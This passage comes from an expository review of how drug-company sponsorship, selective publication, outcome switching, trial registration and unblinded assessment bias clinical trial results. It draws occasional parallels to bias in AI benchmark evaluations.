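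When Bero and colleagues compared all industry-funded trials with the rest, they found no reliable difference. This makes sense if the makers of both drugs being compared sponsor trials, because their opposing biases cancel out. The effect appears only when the trials are grouped by which company funded them. A survey of AI benchmarks could miss a large bias for the same reason if it recorded whether a developer ran each test but not which developer.

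Dose is again a likelier explanation for the pattern than hidden sponsorship. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 trials comparing statins with each other, almost all of which used doses that were not equivalent. About a third of the statin trials in their own study disclosed no funder. They worked out that hidden sponsorship could explain the pattern only if the rival company had secretly funded nearly every undisclosed trial whose conclusion favoured the newer drug, and the newer drug's maker had secretly funded nearly all the other undisclosed trials.

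### The same pairs under different sponsors

Counting wins shows the direction of the bias but not its size. The economist Tamar Oostrom estimated the size by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of 14 trials when Effexor's maker, Wyeth, was the only funder, and in one of three trials with other funding.

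*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) uses 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. It counts a drug as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author, appeared in the authors' conflict-of-interest statements or acknowledgements, or published the data on its own website.

For example, in trials sponsored by paroxetine's maker, 47% of patients responded to paroxetine and 31% to placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to placebo, a difference of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against placebo is therefore 14 points. The calculation subtracts the placebo response rate because that rate was also higher in the sponsored trials.

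Oostrom then used a regression to combine such comparisons for every pair of drugs whose sponsorship varied. On average, a drug's advantage over the placebo, or over the weaker drug if there was no placebo, was 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship by the drug's own maker added 0.17 standard deviations, about half that average. It also raised the chance that a drug came out best in its trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%.

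| Trials compared | Sponsorship effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval | Effect as a share of the average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 49% |
| Only trials published after the drugs' approval | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.25 | 34% |
| All, with larger trials counting for more | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 33% |
| Antidepressants only | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.35 | 60% |
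| Antipsychotics only | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.21 | 30% |
| Pairs with at least one trial free of company funding | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.27 | 39% |
| Pairs with company-funded trials only | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.46 | 83% |

The intervals, calculated from the standard errors in Oostrom's paper, are wide and overlap, so the differences between the rows are mostly suggestive. The larger effect in pairs where every trial had company funding still fits the statin result. Two rival sponsors each push results toward their own drug, whereas a university has no stake in either.

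Oostrom's data partly support the defenders of industry. Companies do fund trials of more effective drugs, and they also choose weaker comparators. Both practices would inflate the difference in a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials, but neither can affect a comparison of trials that test the same pair of treatments. A subtler objection is that drugs with good early results by chance are more likely to win approval, and companies run more of the early trials. Allowing for time since approval reduced the sponsorship effect only from 0.17 to 0.14.

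Oostrom found that, within a pair, sponsored and unsponsored trials used similar doses, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier work on doses. The trials were also similar in length, size and the severity of patients' illness. Adjusting for these and other recorded characteristics left a sponsorship effect of 0.16. Oostrom's best estimate is that the characteristics explain 4% of the effect, but the interval runs from −38% to 45%, so trial design could still explain much of it. Most of Oostrom's data are on antidepressants, whereas Heres and colleagues studied antipsychotics. Oostrom also had no data on how closely staff monitored patients or how willing they were to keep taking the drug.

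The size of the effect may not carry over to other medicines. Psychiatrists measure the effects of these drugs by observing patients and scoring them on a scale, which leaves more room for judgement than a laboratory test. Grading a language model's essay-style answer leaves similar room for judgement, but that is no reason to expect the same 49%.

### Unpublished trials and registration

Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from selective publication after the trials ended. Oostrom also had results from 77 unpublished trials. Sponsored drugs were much more likely to appear in a published trial if they had performed well, while performance made little difference for unsponsored drugs.

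Most unpublished trials are missing from the data. To estimate how many there were, Oostrom looked up antidepressant trials registered on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov between 2006 and 2010. Of the 163 that fitted the criteria, only 23% had results in the data. The share of the effect that unpublished trials explain therefore depends on what one assumes about the rest.

Adding the 77 known unpublished trials shrinks the sponsorship effect by 20%. If each of those represents four similar trials, the reduction is about 50%. It reaches about 90% if every trial in the data, published or not, was one of four that were run and all the missing ones resemble the 77. That last calculation uses each known unpublished trial 19 times, so it depends heavily on those 77 trials. Oostrom calls the exercise back-of-the-envelope, and the standard errors are large. Unpublished trials probably matter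 a great deal, but the 90% figure is an estimate under the strongest of these assumptions.

If hidden results cause the sponsorship effect, registering trials publicly in advance should reduce it. Leading medical journals required registration for trials that started from July 2005. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant drop. The effect was 0.19 standard deviations in unregistered trials and about zero in registered ones, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

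This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence for registration. Only 12% of the sample was registered. Attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, and a 2007 American law required many trials to report their results, though by one estimate fewer than half complied. Also, if three quarters of registered trials still had no visible results, a bias that came from hiding results should have persisted. Perhaps companies stopped deciding whether to publish registered trials based on their results, or perhaps the small sample makes the effect look closer to zero than it is. Other evidence on registration comes from comparing trial plans with the published reports.

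### Investigators with financial ties

Companies also pay many of the people who run trials, as consultants, speakers or employees. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013. They treated the first and last authors of each trial as its principal investigators and searched for financial ties to the drug's maker, both in the published paper and online. Of the 397 investigators, 58% had a tie, including 34 whose ties appeared only in the online search.

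At least one principal investigator had a financial tie in 76% of the positive trials and 49% of the negative ones. Of the trials with a tie, 78% were positive, compared with 52% of those without. Ties and company funding tend to go together. *The ties that bind*, an editorial, gives this as one reason why earlier studies had conflicting results. Ahn and colleagues therefore adjusted for funding, and the odds of a positive result were still 3.6 times as high with a tie (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7).

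Payments could produce this pattern by changing how investigators design or analyse a trial. But companies might also seek out investigators who are good at running successful trials, or who already favour their product, as in the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner described. Ahn and colleagues looked for payments in the two years before publication, when some investigators may already have known that their trial had succeeded. Their study cannot separate these explanations, and they state that it does not establish causation. A study that followed the same investigators before and after their first payment would help to do so.

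The British drug industry's trade body had a different objection. Its head of medical affairs said in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Financial ties between researchers and the pharmaceutical industry* that 43% of the investigators were American, whereas British research funding goes to organisations rather than individuals. The results may well differ between countries, but the point about research funding does not apply, because Ahn and colleagues deliberately excluded research grants and counted only personal gain.

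### Who controls the data

An investigator named on a paper may not have handled the data. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) compared the published reports of 69 industry trials in *The Lancet* with their protocols, the written plans that the journal requires authors to submit. Academic authors entered the data independently in one trial and analysed them independently in two. In 40 trials, the sponsor or a contractor analysed the data without any academic authors.

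Data entry can involve judgement. Lundh and colleagues cite antidepressant trials in which staff coded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a term for unstable mood. An academic who then checks the final tables will not see the miscoding.

Sponsors could also see the accumulating data in 40 of the 69 trials. In 24 of those, they could stop the trial for a broad range of reasons or without any restriction. Checking the data repeatedly with the option to stop inflates false positives unless the statisticians correct for it. Lundh and colleagues did not check whether any sponsor had exploited these powers, so their figures show only how often sponsors had the opportunity.

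Of 12 trials that companies had paid for but seemed to have left to independent researchers, eight involved some influence from the sponsor, such as confidentiality clauses or the power to stop the trial. In four, the protocol gave the sponsor a part in writing or reviewing the paper, but the published paper said the sponsor was not involved in writing it. If other studies counted trials like these as independent, the true gap between sponsored and independent trials is probably larger than those studies measured.

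### Trials that recruited doctors as customers

In a few documented cases, the company was interested in its investigators mainly as future prescribers. In *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) define a seeding trial as one designed to look like science while mainly serving marketing. Their example is a 1999 trial in which the drug company Merck compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. Their evidence came from internal Merck documents that emerged in lawsuits over Vioxx.

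The documents show that Merck planned and ran the trial as a marketing effort (Los Angeles Times, 2008). According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the marketing division designed the trial, collected and analysed the data, and hid its role from the doctors, patients and ethics committees. After Vioxx won approval, Merck tracked how often the participating doctors prescribed it and a competing drug.

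Merck denied that ADVANTAGE was a seeding trial. In an open letter quoted in Pink Sheet's *Merck denys Vioxx seeding study claims*, the company called it a double-blind, randomised trial with "a legitimate scientific purpose". A spokesman told ABC7 New York that the critics, who had disclosed a conflict of interest, had cherry-picked documents. However, one internal email acknowledged that ADVANTAGE might be a seeding study and advised against calling it one. Oostrom quotes Merck's chief scientist, who placed it among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". Merck's description of the methods is compatible with the critics' claim, since a randomised, double-blind trial can still be intended to win over the doctors who run it.

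The other well-documented case is STEPS, a trial of gabapentin (Neurontin) that Parke-Davis ran in the 1990s. Its stated aim was to assess safety and efficacy, but Krumholz, Egilman and Ross concluded that its real aim was to get the recruited doctors to prescribe more of the drug, in an analysis described in The Hospitalist's *Subverting the Scientific Process*. MDedge noted that all three were consultants in litigation over gabapentin, two of them paid by the plaintiffs' side. In a commentary quoted in Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*, a doctor argued that seeding trials depend on deception, because few investigators would knowingly join a study with little or no scientific value.

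In these trials, the company meant taking part to change what the doctors did afterwards, so it did not need them to bend the result. An AI developer that gave early access to its largest customers and called it an evaluation could have the same motive. How often drug companies run such trials is unknown, since both cases came to light through lawsuits. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told ABC7 New York that he would think it was standard practice at some level, but that is an informed guess.

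## Trial plans compared with reports, before and after registration became compulsory

A published paper contains what its authors chose to report, so a reader can't tell from it whether they planned to measure something else. To find out, researchers compare the paper with an older document that the authors could no longer edit, such as the protocol an ethics committee approved or a drug regulator's file on a trial that a company submitted. This comparison can reveal outcome switching, where authors report different outcomes from the ones they planned and don't disclose the change. The older records can also reveal trials that were never published.

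A trial plan can restrain a sponsor only if someone registers it before the trial starts, the sponsor publishes the results for everything in it, and someone checks those results against the plan. Medicine has made much more progress on registering plans than on checking results against them.

### What a plan has to specify

"Improvement in depression" is too vague to check. According to Hróbjartsson and colleagues, a protocol should state exactly what staff will measure and when. It should also state whether the analysis will use the final value or the change since the start, and whether it will compare averages or proportions.

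Researchers could otherwise choose each of these details after seeing the data. Suppose a trial uses two rating scales at four visits. The researchers could report final scores or changes in scores, either as averages or as the share of patients who got better, which makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions of the outcome. If the drug did nothing and the versions were independent, there would be an 81% chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level. In practice the versions overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. An AI developer who promised only to "test coding ability" would have similar freedom.

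### Protocols from Danish ethics committees

For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues had unrestricted access to the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. They found protocols for 274 randomised trials from 1994 and 1995. By 2003, 102 had led to a journal article. The other 172 had never started, never finished or never appeared in print.

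For each of the 102 trials, the researchers compared the latest protocol, including any amendments, with every article that reported final results. In 82 trials, the protocol or the article named a primary outcome, and in 51 of those (62%) the two disagreed about it. Trial authors downgraded a planned primary outcome in 26 trials and dropped one in 20. In 12 trials they promoted a lesser outcome to primary, and in 11 they added a primary outcome that the protocol did not mention. None of the articles mentioned a change.

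The 62% measures how often authors departed from their plans, whether or not the changes introduced bias. The changes favoured statistically significant results in 16 of the 51 trials, non-significant results in 14, and both in 11. Chan and colleagues couldn't tell the direction in the other 10. Some changes towards a non-significant result may still have suited the authors, since a company that measures side effects may hope to find no significant difference.

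The evidence of bias is clearer across all outcomes, of which the median trial had 27. The odds that authors gave enough data for other researchers to use were 2.4 times as high for significant efficacy outcomes as for non-significant ones (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0). If authors fully reported half of the non-significant outcomes, for example, they would fully report about 71% of the significant ones. A survey of published trials, *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, found a similar odds ratio of 2.0.

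For harms, the odds ratio was 4.7. A significant difference could mean that the new drug caused either more harm or less, and the analysis did not distinguish between the two, so the ratio does not rule out companies hiding side effects. Chan and colleagues found no significant association between the size of the bias and who had funded the trial, so selective reporting does not seem limited to companies.

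The researchers also asked the trial authors whether their trials had unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, and the documents showed that all 42 were wrong. The authors may have forgotten, years later, but their answers still could not replace the protocol.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has both the plan and the results of a trial, while an ethics committee usually has only the plan. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support a drug's approval, and must specify the methods in advance. It must then submit the results obtained with those methods, along with raw data that the agency's own statisticians analyse.

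*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used these files to check what doctors could read about 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team searched for an article matching each trial and, if it found none, wrote to the companies.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
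|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA counted 38 of 74 trials (51%) as positive. In the 11 articles that presented a questionable or negative trial as positive, the planned primary outcome had not reached significance. Nine left that result out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a positive result on another outcome.

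The files also show how much missing trials and misleading articles each exaggerated the drugs' advantage over placebo. Across all 74 trials, the FDA's data gave an average advantage of 0.31 standard deviations. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data gave 0.37, while the articles gave 0.41. Roughly 0.06 of the total exaggeration of 0.10 therefore came from leaving trials out, and 0.04 from how the articles reported the rest. A public list of trials would help readers notice the missing ones, but they would find the misleading articles only by comparing each one with its plan.

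Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies and authors had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. The FDA was in a much better position than the journals' readers because it had the plans and all the results, and employed people to compare them.

Failing to publish trial results can lead to deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a drug for irregular heartbeat in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. Nobody published the trial at the time. Drugs of that class went on to cause an estimated 50,000 premature deaths a year in the United States during the 1980s.

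### Choosing when the data end

Authors who report the planned outcome can still mislead readers through the date at which they stop counting. Every trial needs a cut-off date, and one fixed in advance is usually harmless. But it can hide an unwelcome result if the authors choose it after seeing the data, or keep to it when they know what happened afterwards.

The best-known dispute over a cut-off concerns VIGOR, another trial of Merck's Vioxx against naproxen, in more than 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. It mainly compared harm to the stomach and gut, but the investigators also monitored heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Five years later, its editors announced in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group, were missing from the article.

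| | Vioxx | Naproxen | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks without the missing three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Heart attacks with the missing three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Patients with no medical need for aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Patients with no medical need for aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

The shorter count runs to 10 February 2000. The fuller one adds about 383 patient-years in each group, with three heart attacks on Vioxx and none on naproxen. The editors had known about these heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA made updated data public, but assumed that the authors had learned of them too late to include them. A memorandum that emerged in lawsuits over Vioxx later showed that at least two authors knew by early July 2000, two weeks before they submitted their first revision and four and a half months before publication.

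Omitting the cases made Vioxx look safer, but the ratio was already above four without them. The article's interpretation probably did more to reassure readers. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the article attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen, which made it sound like a benefit of the older drug, and gave percentages instead of the numbers of heart attacks. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter from the company, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that Merck acted improperly in developing or marketing the drug "simply false", but did not discuss the three heart attacks.

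In CLASS, a study of the rival painkiller celecoxib, the cut-off changed the main finding. The published article reported fewer ulcers with celecoxib after six months of treatment. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that the authors already had the full 12 months of data, which showed no advantage over the comparator drugs, but did not disclose it. A reader could have noticed that half of the planned period was missing by checking the protocol, but not from the article alone.

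Stopping a trial early because the drug appears to work exaggerates the benefit of drugs that do work, in addition to the extra false positives that come from repeated testing. Suppose that in a trial of 1,000 patients, a measured improvement of 10 points would be just enough for significance. After 250 patients the standard error is twice as large, so the trial can stop only if the measured improvement is at least 20 points. If the true benefit is 10 points, every trial that stops at that stage will report at least twice the true benefit.

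Statistical corrections for repeated testing don't prevent trials that stop early from exaggerating a drug's benefit. They require stronger evidence at early analyses, so fewer trials stop early, but those that do must show an even larger benefit. The exaggeration is much smaller on average across all the trials of a drug, because the trials that continue tend to have less impressive early results. A reader who sees only the trial that stopped early doesn't see the results that offset it.

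Stopping a trial early for other reasons can also make its results unreliable. One trial tested whether anti-inflammatory drugs could prevent Alzheimer's disease. *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006), a cardiologist's critique of that trial, argues that its data on heart problems were impossible to interpret reliably because the researchers had stopped it early without following rigorous procedures.

### The rules since 2005

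ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would require trials to be registered. The requirement took effect in 2005, and the rate of registration rose by 73% within five months.

A 2007 American law then required many trials to be registered. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) describes the law's current requirements, in effect since April 2017. They generally apply to trials of products that the FDA regulates, except for the earliest phase of testing. The sponsor or lead investigator must register the trial no later than 21 days after it starts and post results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The journals' rule requires earlier registration but does not require anyone to post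 results.

Neither rule requires a full analysis plan. A registry entry gives the trial's design, primary outcome, timetable and eligibility criteria, and the researchers may edit it at any time. The registry keeps every version, but its main page shows the latest one. Someone who checks a paper against that page may be comparing it with a plan that the researchers changed after the trial began.

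By February 2023, about 80% of new trials in the group that Decker and Ottaviani studied were registered on time. But of the roughly 50,700 completed or terminated pre-approval drug trials in the registry, only 43.5% had posted any results, though some of the others may not have been legally required to. Based on the paper's figures, about 55% of the trials registered on time had posted results, compared with 30% of those registered late. This doesn't show that registering on time makes sponsors post results, because sponsors who follow one rule may be more likely to follow the other.

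Enforcement has been weak. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA issued its first notice of non-compliance only in April 2021. By April 2023 it had issued four, and none had led to a fine. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) put the fines the government could have collected at over $5 billion. They also noted that many journals that officially support the registration rule still publish trials registered late or not at all.

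### Whether bias fell

The 2022 study by Turner and colleagues repeated the 2008 comparison with four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files contained 30 trials of these drugs, half of them positive. All 15 positive trials led to an article that agreed with the FDA's verdict, as did seven of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of the negative trials of the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' average effect also halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. It disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, although choosing those doses favours successful results.

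This is an improvement, but the evidence comes from only four drugs. All eight trials that were unpublished or misleadingly reported tested just two of them, and five of the eight were unpublished trials of vilazodone. The other two drugs, both approved in 2013, had no such trials. A single company's publication policy could therefore change the percentages a great deal.

The study's list of trials also includes registry numbers, which allow a comparison not made in the study. Of the eight negative trials with a registry number, six led to an article that agreed with the FDA. Of the seven without a number, only one did. All six unpublished trials lacked a number. This pattern would fit the idea that registration makes a trial harder to hide, but the five vilazodone trials make up most of the group without a number. Trials without a number may also be older, from a time when hiding a negative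 result was more acceptable.

The two registered trials with misleading reports both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither found a significant benefit. A single article combined them and used a different method to handle patients who had dropped out, which produced a significant result. The abstract featured that result, while the separate findings appeared on the fifth page of the results section. Registration allowed anyone to discover that the two trials existed, but finding out what was wrong with the article required a comparison with the FDA's files.

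Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and critical studies had drawn so much attention to antidepressants that reporting might have improved anyway. Comparing older and newer drugs can't separate these causes.

Decker and Ottaviani compared trials that researchers registered before starting them with trials registered later, using 10,120 results on primary outcomes from 4,810 trials. They converted each result to a z-score, which is roughly the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. A z-score above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If nobody interferes, about as many results should fall just above 1.96 as just below. A sudden jump in the number of results at 1.96 suggests that researchers tried different analyses until one was significant, known as p-hacking, or left out results that weren't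 significant.

In the trials registered late, results were about 54% more frequent just above the threshold than just below it. The trials registered on time showed no significant jump. Neither group had a jump for secondary outcomes, which matter less for a drug's approval, so the jump appeared only where the researchers had most to gain. Most of the jump came from trials registered late by more than a tenth of the trial's length.

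Careful sponsors might both register trials on time and report honestly, so a difference in results might not be caused by registration. Decker and Ottaviani therefore looked at results within 0.2 of the significance threshold on either side. In trials registered late, 63% of these results were significant, and the share was about 9 percentage points lower in trials registered on time. The gap remained after they adjusted for blinding, independent data monitoring and whether the lead investigator worked for the sponsor. When they compared trials by the same sponsor, the gap was 10 to 12 points, but the evidence was weaker. That gap disappeared when they halved the range around the threshold, though the narrower range contains only about 500 results. The findings fit an effect of registration better than no effect, but they are not conclusive.

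The test also can't detect a switch to an outcome that is far above the threshold, or include results that nobody posted. Only 9.5% of the eligible trials had posted a result precise enough to use. Those trials were larger and better designed than the rest, so the problem may be worse in the others.

Other research is mixed. Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect in registered trials, which is consistent with these findings. But Fang, Gordon and Humphreys, cited by Decker and Ottaviani, found no evidence that the journals' requirement had reduced publication bias in medicine. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues found that registration alone made no difference to signs of p-hacking, but that studies with a complete analysis plan showed fewer. If the same is true in medicine, a short registry entry may leave researchers too much freedom in their analysis.

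### Checking papers as they appear

By 2015, the leading medical journals had required registration for a decade. They had also endorsed CONSORT, a reporting guideline that lets authors change a trial's outcomes after it starts if they disclose and explain the change. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the journals enforced this by checking every trial that five of them published over six weeks in late 2015. The researchers compared each paper with a protocol from before the trial started or, if they couldn't find one, with the registry entry from that time. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

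Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. For 13 of the trials, they left out at least one planned primary outcome. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without identifying them as new.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials. They used a template, listed the discrepancies and did not comment on motives.

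| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *BMJ* published the two letters it received as online comments and formally corrected one of the trials.

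Editors gave several reasons for their resistance. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* cited lack of space, although papers in those two journals had reported more than 100 unplanned outcomes. *JAMA* considered registry errors the responsibility of the people who run the registry. The *New England Journal* pointed out that interested readers could compare the paper, the registry entry and the protocol. Goldacre and colleagues had made this comparison for 67 trials, and each took them between one and seven hours.

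The editors of *Annals* made a more serious objection, arguing that planned outcomes can turn out to be badly chosen and that planning in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". They are right that a trial can improve on its plan, and Chan and colleagues also listed legitimate reasons for changing an outcome. But the guideline already allows for changes that authors disclose to readers, and the trial reports in COMPare disclosed the change for only about 14% of the new outcomes.

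The trial teams were more willing to engage. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in a companion paper also titled *COMPare*, analysed the replies that 20 research teams sent to the 23 published letters. Some teams said they had fixed their outcomes before anyone learned which patients had received which treatment. This offers some protection, since it is hard to pick a flattering outcome without knowing which group did better, but it depends on the blinding having worked, and outsiders have to take the team's word for it. Other teams referred to protocols that were not public. One trial had different outcomes in two registries and a protocol from about the same time, so its team could have matched the paper to whichever plan suited them.

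Another team thought COMPare's counting method exaggerated the problem. Their *BMJ* trial measured depression and anxiety at several visits, and Goldacre and colleagues found 21 undisclosed additions by treating each time point as a separate outcome. This method does make one decision look like 21, so the number of additions per trial is a poor guide to how misleading a paper is. Time points still matter, as the six-month results in CLASS showed. The complaint applies less to the share of primary outcomes that authors reported correctly.

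Goldacre and colleagues were also judging replies to their own criticism, so they were not neutral. They tried to compensate by publishing every coding sheet and the correspondence. After that scrutiny, they knew of two errors among the 756 discrepancies they had identified. When they examined six objections from the *New England Journal* about one trial, they found that the journal's editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

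Turner and colleagues favour doing the check before the results exist. Under a system called Registered Reports, a journal reviews the question and methods before the study begins and provisionally decides whether to publish on that basis. The journal then already has the plan when the paper arrives, and a disappointing result is no reason to reject the paper. More than 300 journals offered or required this by November 2021, but the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

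## Experiments that changed who assesses and who appoints the assessor

Sponsored trials differ from independent ones in many ways besides who judged the patients, so comparisons between them leave much open to dispute. Experiments that keep the patients the same and change only the assessor can settle more. Medical researchers have often done this for practical reasons, by having two people judge each patient when only one of them knew the treatment. Changing who appoints the assessor is harder, and the most direct test of it was done with factories.

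### Two assessors for the same patients

In a 1991 trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, some of the neurologists who examined the patients knew which treatment each patient had received, and others did not. Plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of a patient's blood, had a significant effect according to the neurologists who knew, but not according to those who didn't. The example became famous, but Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* that the discrepancy appeared at only some time points and for only one of the two treatments, so it might not be typical.

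Hróbjartsson's team searched for every randomised trial in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They obtained results for 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In ten, the trial team had wanted to check the unblinded assessments or use them as a backup when blinded ones were missing. For each trial, Hróbjartsson's team calculated the treatment's effect twice, once from each set of assessments. Both calculations had the same dose, comparator and sponsor, and nearly all the same patients, so none of these can explain a difference between the two results.

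On average, the odds ratio from the unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from the blinded assessors, an exaggeration of 36%. Suppose there are 100 patients on each treatment, and blinded assessors find that treatment failed in 40 on the new one and 50 on the old one. With an exaggeration of that size, unblinded assessors would find 30 failures instead of 40 on the new treatment if they still found 50 on the old one.

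The group then repeated the analysis for rating-scale scores (2013). *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) extended it to the time until an event. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial methods, presents the three results together.

| Type of outcome | Trials | Average exaggeration by unblinded assessors | 95% interval |
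|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as whether a wound healed | 21 | 36% (odds ratio) | 4% to 57% |
| Score on a scale, such as severity of illness | 16 | 0.23 standard deviations | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Time until an event, such as a fracture healing | 7 | 27% (hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur) | 7% to 43% |

On the rating scales, the blinded assessors found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, so an extra 0.23 makes the treatments look about two thirds better than they were.

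In trials with yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessors were too optimistic about patients in both groups, especially those on the new treatment. They recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the new-treatment groups. In the median trial, reclassifying only 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded estimates. In the multiple sclerosis trial, reclassifying two of 140 patients would have been enough.

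An assessor can therefore agree with a blinded colleague about almost every participant and still bias the trial. The rating-scale trial with the largest bias used a scale on which assessors usually agree closely (a published agreement score of 0.87 out of 1). The same problem could affect judge models, which the International Network's guide advises evaluators to check against human scores. A judge that agreed with people on 97% of outputs could still decide a close comparison if all its errors favoured one side.

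The direction of the bias depends on what the assessor expects. Four trials in the time-to-event study compared a new oral form of a drug for a viral eye infection with the established intravenous form. Unblinded assessors in these trials favoured the older treatment by about a third, although the interval (from 2% in the other direction to 82%) only just includes no bias. Perhaps the doctors doubted that a pill could work as well as a drip. Knowing who paid for a trial would not have been enough to predict this. The table excludes these four trials. Pooling them with the other seven reduces the average exaggeration to 12%, which is no longer significant.

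The individual trials varied greatly, and Hróbjartsson's team advise against using the 36% to correct other trials. None of the trials had a clearly objective outcome such as death, and in every trial the two assessments also differed in some other way. In some, one assessor saw the patient and the other saw a photograph. The bias seemed larger for more subjective outcomes, but the difference was not significant.

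Across 43 trials found up to 2024, with yes-or-no outcomes and rating scales combined, the average exaggeration is 29% (8% to 45%). It is 43% in industry-funded trials, but the interval is wide (12% to 63%), so the difference may be due to chance.

### Why a larger study found no effect of blinding

The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), reached a very different result. It used 142 meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials that address the same treatment question, some with blinding and some without. The researchers compared the two kinds of trial within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences. The study included 1,153 trials, far more than the studies with two assessors.

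For subjective outcomes, the researchers compared 397 trials with and without blinded assessors. The ratio of the odds ratios was 1.01, where 1 means no difference and a lower number means that unblinded trials exaggerate the treatment's effect. Blinding the patients or the staff treating them also made no clear difference. The degree of subjectivity didn't matter in the expected way either, since the ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective. The researchers were surprised and gave several possible explanations.

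Blinded and unblinded trials also differ in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that unblinded trials may more often be pragmatic, meaning that they admit a wide range of patients and do little to ensure that patients take the treatment. The treatment may therefore work less well in those trials. Suppose the true odds ratio is 0.60 in the strictly run, blinded trials and 0.80 in the pragmatic, unblinded ones, where a lower ratio means a larger benefit. If unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit enough to lower the odds ratio by 25%, the pragmatic trials will report 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Comparing the two groups of trials will then show no effect of blinding, even though the odds ratios from a blinded and an unblinded assessor in the same trial would differ by 25%.

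That example shows how both findings can be right, but it doesn't show that this is what happened. Moustgaard and colleagues expected most confounding to work in the opposite direction, because trials without blinding tend to have other weaknesses that inflate their results. Adjusting for three such factors, one at a time, hardly changed the estimates.

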